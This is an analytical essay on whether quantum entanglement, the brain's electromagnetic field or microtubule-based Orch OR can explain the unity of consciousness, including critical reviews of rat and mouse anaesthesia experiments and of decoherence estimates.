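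In *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* (2023), Georgiev gives a rule for counting minds. If a system's state is the product of separate states, the system is a collection of minds. If its state can't be split up this way, the system is one mind. A pair of particles in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 would therefore have one very simple mind, and neither particle would have a mind of its own. He supports this by counting choices, where a choice between two equally likely results amounts to one bit. Because the two particles' results always match, the pair makes only one such choice, rather than the two we might count if we looked at each particle alone.

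The rule is another anti-nesting principle. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) says the rule is meant to avoid minds within minds. According to *Quantum information in neural systems* (2021), Alice and Bob, two people with separate quantum states, are two minds, and the pair isn't conscious. This would exclude the United States too. Unlike Putnam, Georgiev has a reason for his rule besides avoiding group minds, because the parts of an entangled system lack a definite quantum state, while the whole has one. However, this reason only works for someone who already accepts that having a definite quantum state is what makes something a mind.

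### Where an entangled subject would end

Entanglement is extremely common. As Gambini and Pullin say, it normally results when things interact, and the electrons in any atom with more than one are entangled. The two electrons in a helium atom would therefore form a subject, and a helium balloon would contain an enormous number of them. *Non-separability of Physical Systems as a Foundation of Consciousness* (2022) accepts this kind of consequence. It hypothesises that a system is conscious exactly when two or more of its features have a joint state that can't be split into separate states, although the amount of consciousness is usually minuscule. As stated, the hypothesis seems to cover even a single atom whose path through a magnet depends on its spin.

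Panpsychists are used to the number of tiny subjects, but it is harder to explain why Marcel isn't part of a much bigger one. If his brain becomes entangled with one molecule of the air in the room, the brain has no definite state of its own, like one particle in the pair. By Georgiev's rule, the brain then has no mind, and only the brain and the molecule together have one. Because the molecule has collided with others, the subject would quickly come to include the room and eventually, perhaps, the whole universe. Entanglement was supposed to turn many small subjects into one, but nothing in it limits that subject to Marcel's brain.

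Georgiev supposes that molecules in the brain start out as many elementary minds and become entangled in larger and larger clusters. When a cluster's energy reaches a certain threshold, the cluster is a conscious self. It then has to choose one of the outcomes open to it. This collapse ends the cluster's growth and breaks it into separate parts again. Some parts carry signals to the muscles, new ones bring signals from the senses, and the cycle starts again.

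He says that experiments will have to determine the threshold, but expects it to be slightly below the total energy that a working human brain uses. That would stop the universe from becoming one mind, but he has chosen the figure to give a self of about the right size. The threshold also determines only how much energy a subject has, not where the subject is, so a cluster could reach it while including some of Marcel's skull. Molecules in a large bowl of hot soup also interact and become entangled, so something would have to prevent the soup from reaching the threshold.

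Pearce doesn't believe in collapse. He draws a mind's boundary where a system's orderly superposition becomes lost in its surroundings, which he describes as the mind coming unstuck. By this test, superfluid helium, superconducting devices, waking brains and perhaps future quantum computers are subjects, while ordinary computers, plants, rocks and the population of the United States are not. But when this happens, the entanglement spreads to more and more things rather than disappearing, and Pearce admits that a looser coherence persists. So he needs to say how orderly a superposition has to be, and orderliness is a matter of degree. Communication between neurons was supposed to be unsuitable as a basis for unity because it, too, is a matter of degree.

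Gambini and Pullin's proposal requires a large system in the brain that stays entangled within itself while remaining fairly isolated from its surroundings. They suggest, among other possibilities, a set of entangled phosphate molecules that the physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to find such a system. If one existed, its isolation would give Marcel a natural boundary, though it couldn't be completely isolated because it would have to exchange signals with his neurons.

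### Whether an entangled state is like an experience

David Chalmers thinks quantum holism, the view that we are entangled wholes, deserves to be taken seriously. In a passage that Qualia Computing reprints, he says the biggest worry may be that the structure of a brain's quantum state is quite different from the structure of experience.

Suppose that one neuron responds to red and another to squares, and write 1 for a neuron that is firing and 0 for one that isn't. When Marcel looks at a red square, both neurons fire, so their state is |11⟩. This is the product of two separate states, so by Georgiev's rule it belongs to two minds. The neurons could belong to one mind if they were in an entangled state such as (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, which combines both of them firing with neither of them firing. But Marcel just sees a red square, not a combination of a red square and nothing. Defenders could say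 that the important entanglement is among much smaller things, such as electrons, while both neurons keep firing. That is possible, but they would have to give up the simple idea that the red is joined to the square because the two neurons are entangled. They would also have to explain how states of electrons come to be about red and square.

Pearce replies to Chalmers that there may be no mismatch at the right timescale. He adds that we should compare experience with the mathematical space of quantum states, which has vastly more dimensions than ordinary space. His experiment is supposed to detect the match. But until someone runs it, his reply gives no positive reason to expect that a view of a room, with its near and far objects, would correspond to a superposition.

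One could avoid the problem by saying that experience needn't have the same structure as its physical basis. Chalmers warns that experience would then either have no effects or require a very different physics. This reply would also weaken the case for quantum theories, because if the structure of experience needn't match anything in its physical basis, it is hard to insist that the unity of experience must match something there.

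Gambini and Pullin think entanglement explains why experience seems smooth although brains consist of separate cells, because the parts of an entangled system don't have separate states. They attribute the other features of experience, such as the arrangement of things in a visual scene, to evolution. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for what a system will do, so they suppose that experience can influence which neurons fire. Animals whose experience gave them a better picture of their surroundings would then have survived more often.

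However, they also hold that the laws of physics have no exceptions. If Marcel's neurons always fire as often as the quantum probabilities require, his experience can't make useful firings more frequent than physics already makes them. They could reply that the experience is the inner side of the state that determines the probabilities, so evolution selects both together. But this reply doesn't depend on quantum chance, since a panpsychist could say the same in a classical world.

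Even a perfect match in structure wouldn't explain why an entangled system has experience. Physicists routinely make entangled pairs of photons, and each pair has one state, but that is no evidence that it feels anything. Gambini and Pullin agree that entanglement couldn't explain experience by itself, and say it can do so only if the basic things in physics already have something like experience. So entanglement can offer panpsychists and panprotopsychists a way to combine what they already believe in. A materialist who adopted it would have a whole in the brain that was more than its parts, but would still need to explain why that whole was conscious.

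### The brain's electromagnetic field

Field theories of consciousness avoid many of these difficulties because nobody doubts that the brain's electromagnetic field exists. When a neuron fires, charged atoms move across its membrane and change the electric field around it. The molecular geneticist Johnjoe McFadden has argued since 2002 that consciousness is a part of this field. Neurons' contributions to the field add up when many fire in step, and largely cancel out when they fire out of step. He thinks this explains why synchronised activity often goes with attention and awareness. The field also acts back on neurons, and can make a neuron fire if it is already close to firing. Experiments on slices of brain tissue support this, since electric fields about as weak as the brain's own can alter the timing of neurons' firing. On McFadden's view, Marcel lifts his cup deliberately when his conscious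 field influences the neurons that control his arm.

McFadden believes that the brain's electromagnetic field also explains the unity of consciousness. The information in a neural network is scattered among its neurons, but the field at any point depends on many neurons at once. He thinks the field therefore brings their information together in a single physical thing.

But the field at a point is a sum, which doesn't preserve the separate contributions. If two neurons contribute 3 and 4 units, the result is 7, just as if they had contributed 2 and 5. One would have to measure the field in many places to find out what each neuron contributed, and then the information is spread out again. A single neuron also adds up signals from thousands of others, and McFadden doesn't think this gives the neuron a unified experience of them.

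The brain's electromagnetic field is also not clearly more of a whole than a network of neurons is. A classical field has no gaps, but each of its regions has a definite state, so it resembles the two coins and not the entangled particles. Changes in the field are also local, because they spread from each point to the next, even though they cross the brain in about half a billionth of a second, far faster than nerve signals. So if the third premise of the argument excludes neurons, it also excludes a classical field. Defenders of field theories have to say that being continuous is enough to make something one. But classical physics also treats the water in a pond as continuous, so they would need another reason to think that a brain's field has a unified experience and a pond doesn't.

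There is also only one electromagnetic field, which extends through Marcel's skull to his teacup and the radio next door. In 2023, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggested that the field's topology might determine where he ends as a subject. Topology concerns the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. One can't turn a ring into a ball, for example, without cutting it or filling the hole. Fields can have such features too. On the Sun, magnetic field lines sometimes break and rejoin, so that a loop separates from the rest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that a subject is a pocket of the field with a boundary of this kind.

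This answers one of the questions that entanglement left open. A smooth physical process can pinch off a pocket, and whether the pocket is separate is then a definite fact, just as two drops of water can approach each other slowly and then become one. The boundary doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the world. But a boundary only separates inside from outside. The walls of a room also have a definite location, and they don't unite the experiences of the people in it. Topology might determine which parts of the field would belong to Marcel if parts of a field could share an experience, but it doesn't explain how they could. Defenders also need to say which pockets are conscious, since fields outside brains may have pockets too, and one pocket could lie inside another.

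### Scanners and stimulation

If an experience is a pattern in the electromagnetic field, putting a person's head in a much stronger field should affect the experience. Many hospital scanners use a magnetic field of 3 tesla, about 60,000 times as strong as the Earth's. Brain activity produces a magnetic field of about a trillionth of a tesla or less just outside the head. Yet people in scanners stay awake, follow instructions and notice the noise. They don't report that their sights and sounds have stopped being parts of one experience.

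McFadden can reply that the magnet's field is steady and hardly affects neurons at rest, so it neither carries information nor changes what the brain does. Only the changing patterns that neurons create and respond to would count as conscious. The reply is sensible, but it makes the field's interaction with neurons more important than the field itself. A functionalist could accept all of it and treat the field as another way for neurons to signal each other.

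The scanner is a bigger problem for a boundary that depends on the magnetic field's topology. The magnet's field is trillions of times stronger than the brain's, so the lines of the combined field run almost straight through the head, without any loops or pockets that the brain's own field had. If such a pocket were the boundary of Marcel's mind, that boundary should disappear when he enters the scanner. Defenders could look to the electric field instead, which a steady magnet barely changes in someone who is lying still. But a weak current passed between electrodes on the scalp changes that field too. It usually produces a field in the brain of less than one volt per metre, similar to the brain's own field between its cells. People typically feel some tingling on the skin, but no change in where their experience begins and ends. The much stronger electric fields across the membranes of neurons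 would survive, but a boundary there would enclose single cells unless something else connected them.

Stronger stimulation does change experience. A rapid magnetic pulse over the back of the head can make someone see a flash of light, and one over the areas that control movement can make a finger twitch. But these pulses make neurons fire, so every theory on which neural activity matters predicts these effects.

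To distinguish a field theory from a functional one, researchers would have to change the field while all the neurons kept firing exactly as before. But then the person would give the same report whether or not her experience had changed, as in Chalmers's story of the switch between two circuits, so her report would not help. If the neurons fired differently, she might report a change, but a functionalist could attribute it to the different firing.

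## Microtubules and anaesthesia in rats

Anaesthetic drugs make people unconscious reversibly, so they can be used to test theories about what consciousness depends on in the brain. One such theory is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, which the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed in the 1990s. On this theory, each moment of experience is an event in which a quantum state spread over many neurons settles into one of several alternatives.

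Penrose and Hameroff think this happens in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide. Microtubules hold cells in shape, pull chromosomes apart when cells divide, and act as tracks for carrying supplies. Their walls are made of a peanut-shaped protein called tubulin, and each neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Liver cells have microtubules too, but Hameroff and Penrose argue in *Consciousness in the universe* (2014) that those in neurons are better suited to storing and processing information. Neurons don't divide, so they don't have to keep taking their microtubules apart. Short microtubules also form networks in the branches where a neuron receives signals.

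The theory describes a repeating cycle:

1. Signals from other neurons affect the tubulins in a neuron's branches. Rings of atoms inside each tubulin have electrons that can shift one way or the other, like a switch with two positions. Hameroff and Penrose now think the direction of the electrons' spin may matter more than their position.
2. Tubulins enter superpositions of the two positions. Those in many neurons become entangled and carry out a quantum computation together.
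3. The superposition reaches a threshold that depends on gravity, and reduces to one definite arrangement. A moment of experience occurs.
4. The new arrangement influences which neurons fire.

Hameroff and Penrose believe that reductions happen throughout the universe, each with a brief "proto-conscious" experience that has no meaning. They think a reduction amounts to real consciousness only if a brain has organised, or orchestrated, it. Their theory is therefore close to panprotopsychism.

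Penrose began with Gödel's theorem, from which he argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer program can do. He concluded that the brain must use some physical process no program could simulate, and he thought the reduction of quantum states was the only serious candidate. Many logicians reject this argument, but the claims about microtubules and anaesthetics don't depend on it.

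### How long a superposition would last

In standard quantum mechanics, a superposition develops smoothly until somebody measures it, and then only one alternative remains. Physicists disagree about what happens at that point. Penrose thinks that gravity causes the change and that no observer is necessary. A mass bends space and time slightly, so a mass in a superposition of two places would bend them in two ways at once. He proposes that this is unstable and lasts on average for

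τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. E_G is the energy it would take to move the two versions of the mass from the same place to their separate positions if gravity were the only force between them. A heavier object has a larger E_G, so its superposition ends sooner.

Hameroff and Penrose estimate how many tubulins would reduce after 25 milliseconds. They chose this time because brain waves of about 40 cycles a second often accompany consciousness. When electrons in a tubulin shift by a nanometre, they may move nearby carbon nuclei by about the width of a nucleus. For one carbon nucleus, E_G is roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus and a is its radius:

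(6.7 × 10⁻¹¹) × (2.0 × 10⁻²⁶)² / (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules

A single nucleus would therefore stay in superposition for about 300,000 years. For reduction to occur after 25 milliseconds, E_G must be 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules, which requires about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as about 9,000 carbon atoms, so that many nuclei would make up some 40 billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose's rough figure is 20 billion. If one tubulin in a thousand took part, 20,000 neurons would supply those 20 billion.

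Because 25 milliseconds is a long time for a quantum state to survive in a warm brain, Hameroff and Penrose now suggest that reductions may happen after only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Two microtubule vibrations of 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second would drift in and out of step 40 times a second, and this slow beat could match the brain waves. But a time 2.5 million times shorter requires 2.5 million times as many tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose say this would involve about a billion neurons, or one per cent of the brain. For that to be enough, about five per cent of each neuron's tubulins would have to take part. If only one in a thousand did, as in their earlier estimate, the state would need more than half the neurons in the brain.

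### Underground tests of collapse

Before Penrose, the physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a very similar rule. According to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), collapse should give off radiation in Diósi's model. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported searching for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under an Italian mountain that blocks most cosmic rays. They detected too little radiation for the simplest version of Diósi's model to be true.

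The model remains viable if one treats the mass of each nucleus as spread over a region not much smaller than an atom. But shifting a nucleus by its own width would then barely change where its mass was, so E_G would be more than a trillion times smaller than in the calculation above. A reduction after 25 milliseconds would then require more tubulins than a brain contains.

This doesn't refute Orch OR, because Penrose's version doesn't have to involve radiation. Hameroff and Penrose describe a more direct test, in which physicists would put a crystal a hundredth of a millimetre across into a superposition of two positions a nucleus's width apart. If Penrose is right, the superposition should end by itself within seconds or minutes. In 2014 they considered the experiment close to the limit of what was technically possible.

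### From anaesthetics to unity

The neuroscientist Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that experiments already favour a quantum theory of this kind, and that such a theory explains the unity of consciousness. His case requires four claims:

- Anaesthetics cause unconsciousness at least partly by acting on microtubules.
- They do so by disturbing quantum states there.
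- These quantum states extend across many neurons.
- A single quantum state of this kind would be a single experience.

Someone could accept any of these and reject the next. A functionalist, for instance, could accept that anaesthetics act on microtubules as easily as that they act on the membranes of neurons.

### Eight rats and a cancer drug

Isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, binds to many proteins in the brain, including tubulin. If isoflurane works by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises them might delay its effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this in Wiest's laboratory with epothilone B, a stabilising drug that reaches the brain (*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, 2024).

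The researchers exposed eight male rats to 4 per cent isoflurane and turned them on their backs. If a rat couldn't get all four paws on the ground within 30 seconds, they counted it as unconscious and recorded the time. Each rat had three to six sessions before receiving the injected drug and eight to eleven afterwards. The people taking the measurements didn't know which injections contained the drug.

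After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness, and the average time rose in seven of the eight rats. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.0016. The delay was 1.9 times the spread of the measurements, a ratio known as Cohen's *d*, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

The main weakness is that every rat had its drug sessions last, so the rats may simply have been getting used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated from pairs of earlier sessions that this tolerance would add about 40 seconds, which they thought too little to explain the delay. But the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 10.5 seconds a day to a rise of 14.5, which would add nearly four minutes over the 16 days they considered. Four other rats that never received the drug were also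 69 seconds slower after about 70 days of sessions.

The estimated delay also depends on eight extreme measurements. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 37 to 109 seconds with them and 13 to 43 seconds without them. If they are excluded, 40 seconds of tolerance could account for nearly all of the delay. A comparison group that went through the same schedule without the drug would have made the result much easier to interpret.

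Even if epothilone B caused the delay, it may not have done so by protecting microtubules from isoflurane. Microtubules carry materials to synapses, so a drug that stabilises them could change how neurons communicate. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that such a classical explanation is possible, but point out that other studies have traced isoflurane's effects on synapses to other proteins and to mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Those studies don't address the effects of epothilone B, however, which are what the classical explanation is about. A simpler possibility is that the drug made the rats breathe less. The rats inhaled a high concentration of isoflurane, and the researchers measured how fast it worked. If a rat breathed less, the gas would take longer to reach its brain, even if its brain was just as sensitive as before.

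In *Wellesley team's new research on anesthesia unlocks important clues*, Schmeidel quotes Wiest, who thinks the result supports a quantum theory because he knows of no classical way in which an anaesthetic could generally cause unconsciousness by binding to microtubules. This is a weak reason, because nobody has shown that there is a quantum way either.

### The opposite result in mice

*Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (Li, You and Martyn, 2025) used a better design. The researchers randomly assigned mice to receive a drug or salt water for two to five weeks, with 11 or 12 mice per group. They then raised the concentration of isoflurane in small steps and estimated the level at which half the mice could no longer right themselves.

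| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane needed with the drug | Isoflurane needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Breaks down | 0.74% | 0.98% |

If stabilising microtubules protects animals against isoflurane, the mice should have needed more of the gas after either stabilising drug. They needed slightly more after paclitaxel, but epothilone D, a close relative of the drug the rats received, made them much more sensitive to isoflurane. Vinblastine, which destabilises microtubules, also made them much more sensitive.

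*Conscious active inference II* (2025), a paper from Wiest's laboratory, says the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that drugs of this kind interact with isoflurane. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, write that the mouse study broadly replicated the rat experiment. Neither paper mentions that epothilone had the opposite effect. The species, drug and dose all differed, so the mouse study doesn't show that the rat result was wrong. But it isn't a replication, and there is no longer a simple rule connecting stable microtubules with resistance to anaesthesia.

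Li and colleagues suggest that the drugs had different effects because they bind to tubulin in different ways, and they still regard microtubules as a likely target of anaesthetics. Other results in the study make this less certain. Morphine made mice more resistant to isoflurane than any of the cancer drugs did, although morphine doesn't mainly target microtubules. Mice given epothilone D had more carbon dioxide in their blood, so the drug may have affected their breathing.

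Evidence from surgery is mixed too. Breast cancer patients who had taken drugs like paclitaxel needed more painkillers during their operations than other patients, but not significantly more anaesthetic.

### Other things isoflurane does

Wiest also has a more general reason to think that microtubules are the main target. Anaesthetic gases that dissolve more easily in olive oil work at lower doses, and this holds for gases of very different kinds. Half a dose of one gas plus half a dose of another also works like a full dose. Both facts suggest that the gases all act on the same target. Wiest cites a computer model in which the way anaesthetics bind to tubulin predicted their potency, and says that no other candidate target can match this.

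The model shows that tubulin could be the common target, but experiments on other proteins provide more direct evidence. In *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025), researchers altered a single building block of a protein that releases calcium inside cells. Isoflurane no longer activated the protein, and the mice became resistant to the gas. Wiest accepts that isoflurane works partly through receptors for GABA, a chemical that quietens neurons. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) describes evidence that isoflurane also reduces the energy supply at synapses. A similar experiment on tubulin, which stopped isoflurane from binding but left the microtubules working normally, would be much more informative than experiments with stabilising drugs. Microtubules may contribute to anaesthesia,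 but there is little reason yet to think that they are the main target.

### Whether quantum states could survive in a warm cell

Decoherence is the loss of observable quantum interference when a system interacts with its surroundings, and molecules in a warm, wet cell collide constantly. According to *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The longer time, for microtubules, is 250 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

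Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied to Tegmark in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (2002). According to Khan and colleagues, the main point of the reply was that Tegmark had placed the two alternatives tens of nanometres apart, whereas in Orch OR the distance is about a ten-millionth of that. After corrections, Hagan and colleagues calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. This is at least 250 times too short for the original version of the theory, but more than long enough for reductions after 10⁻⁸ seconds. *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010) puts the corrected time in milliseconds. Ma and Wang give it as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, but this must be a mistake, since the 2002 paper concludes that its times suit the theory.

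The critics and defenders also disagree about the physics behind these numbers. Hagan and his co-authors objected that Tegmark's formula makes quantum states last longer at higher temperatures, contrary to experience. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) replies that they are mistaken about the range of temperatures involved.

Wiest adds that energy from food might keep many tubulins in a living cell vibrating in step, as the physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed for biological molecules in general. Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues analysed this idea in 2009 and concluded, in Wiest's summary, that the brain is too cold for such vibrations to produce useful quantum states. Defenders object that Reimers's group modelled simple chains of molecules, not tubes. So none of the calculations settles whether a microtubule could remain in the right kind of superposition for long enough, and the answer depends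 heavily on which superposition is meant.

### Light in a test tube

Wiest therefore relies on experiments that have found quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature. Two of these experiments used ultraviolet light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and releases some of the energy as a faint glow.

Kalra and colleagues (2023) measured how far energy travelled along microtubules before it was lost. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the energy travelled 6.6 nanometres normally, 5.8 with isoflurane and 5.6 with etomidate, another anaesthetic. Wiest infers that anaesthetics may cause unconsciousness by damping quantum processes in microtubules.

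Ma and Wang agree that the distance of 6.6 nanometres is hard to explain if the energy hops classically from one molecule to the next. But this distance is shorter than one tubulin, and the anaesthetics reduced it by only 12 to 15 per cent. Kalra's team suggested that the anaesthetics had changed how electric forces act inside the protein. The experiment showed that the drugs can affect microtubules, but not that this effect causes unconsciousness.

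Babcock and colleagues (2024) studied superradiance, in which many molecules share the energy of absorbed light and release it together, faster than they would separately. They found that tubulin re-emitted a larger fraction of the light it absorbed when it was assembled into microtubules. This fitted their calculations, in which tens of thousands of tryptophans act together. Superradiance is a collective quantum effect, so the experiment is good evidence against the claim that microtubules are too warm for any such effect. However, the researchers had to supply the ultraviolet light, and superradiance involves molecules sharing light energy, whereas Orch OR requires a superposition in which the nuclei of billions of tubulins are in two places at once.

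Ma and Wang also mention a quantum state in microtubules that lasted 10⁻⁸ seconds, the time the newer version of Orch OR needs. But how long a molecule stores light energy is different from how long it stays in a superposition. An ordinary fluorescent dye can also store light energy for several nanoseconds, and nobody takes this as a sign that it performs quantum computations.

### One state across many neurons

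A quantum state would have to extend far beyond one microtubule to explain Marcel's unified experience. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that entanglement spreads through gap junctions, tiny channels that connect some neighbouring neurons. Small molecules can pass through these channels, but microtubules are much too wide, so the entanglement would have to cross from the microtubules in one cell to those in the next.

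Khan and colleagues say that Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has shown that microtubule states can span several neurons. In neurons grown in a dish, the group found very fast microtubule vibrations that accompanied firing in the same neuron and in others. Ma and Wang consider this important but want independent laboratories to confirm it. Even if other laboratories do, the vibrations might only be correlated, like the matching coins in their boxes, rather than entangled.

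Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez (2022) claimed to have found entanglement in living people. They scanned people's brains with an unusual sequence of pulses, designed to cancel the ordinary signal from the hydrogen nuclei in water. In people who were awake, a small signal remained that rose and fell with the heartbeat, and it faded when they fell asleep. A later study found that the signal was related to short-term memory.

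They inferred that the nuclei were entangled, and that something in the brain had entangled them. They borrowed the second step from proposals for testing whether gravity is a quantum force, which rely on the argument that anything able to entangle two quantum systems can't be classical.

Warren (2023) disputed the claim of entanglement. Each heartbeat moves the brain and the blood in it, and scanners are very sensitive to movement. Ordinary magnetic interactions between distant nuclei can also produce signals like the one Kerskens and Pérez saw, and slight changes to the pulse sequence can create or remove such signals. Wiest says Warren offered no classical explanation of the signal, but Ma and Wang say he suggested several possible causes without showing that any of them produced it. Kerskens and Pérez replied that their controls were adequate. When Ma and Wang reviewed the dispute in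 April 2026, they knew of no published independent replication.

The signal's disappearance in sleep is also less informative than it sounds, because heart rate and blood flow change in sleep too. And the scanner detected nuclei in water, so even if the entanglement were real, it wouldn't show that microtubules were involved.

### Whether one reduction would be one experience

Suppose a single quantum state did extend over thousands of neurons. According to Hameroff and Penrose, it reduces everywhere at once, so all the tubulins involved take part in one event. Their theory answers some questions that other quantum theories leave open. A moment of experience happens when the state reduces, and it depends on exactly the tubulins that were in the superposition. If the state becomes entangled with its surroundings too early, it reduces randomly and produces no more than proto-conscious experience,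 so Marcel's mind doesn't grow to include the room.

It is still an assumption that one reduction has one subject, as it was for Gambini and Pullin's entangled systems. Wiest makes this assumption explicit by proposing that the pattern of entanglement in the brain's quantum state corresponds to the things a person experiences together. Ma and Wang think this is an advance, but point out that it relies on substantial metaphysical assumptions and does not explain why experiences have the particular qualities they do.

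The newer version of the theory makes the assumption harder to use. If reductions happen about ten million times a second, a 25-millisecond beat contains about 250,000 of them. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that these slow beats might be the conscious moments. But then a moment of tasting tea would consist of many separate reductions instead of one, and something would have to join them into a single experience.

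Anaesthetising a rat can't show whether its experiences were unified, because it loses them either way. Split-brain patients are more relevant. The fibres that surgeons cut communicate mostly through chemical synapses, not through the gap junctions that Hameroff and Penrose rely on. If cutting these fibres divides a patient's experience, defenders of Orch OR need to explain why it would break up an entangled state. If the patient's experience stays unified, as Pinto and colleagues believe, the theory's defenders need to find a connection between the hemispheres that survives the operation and could keep them entangled.
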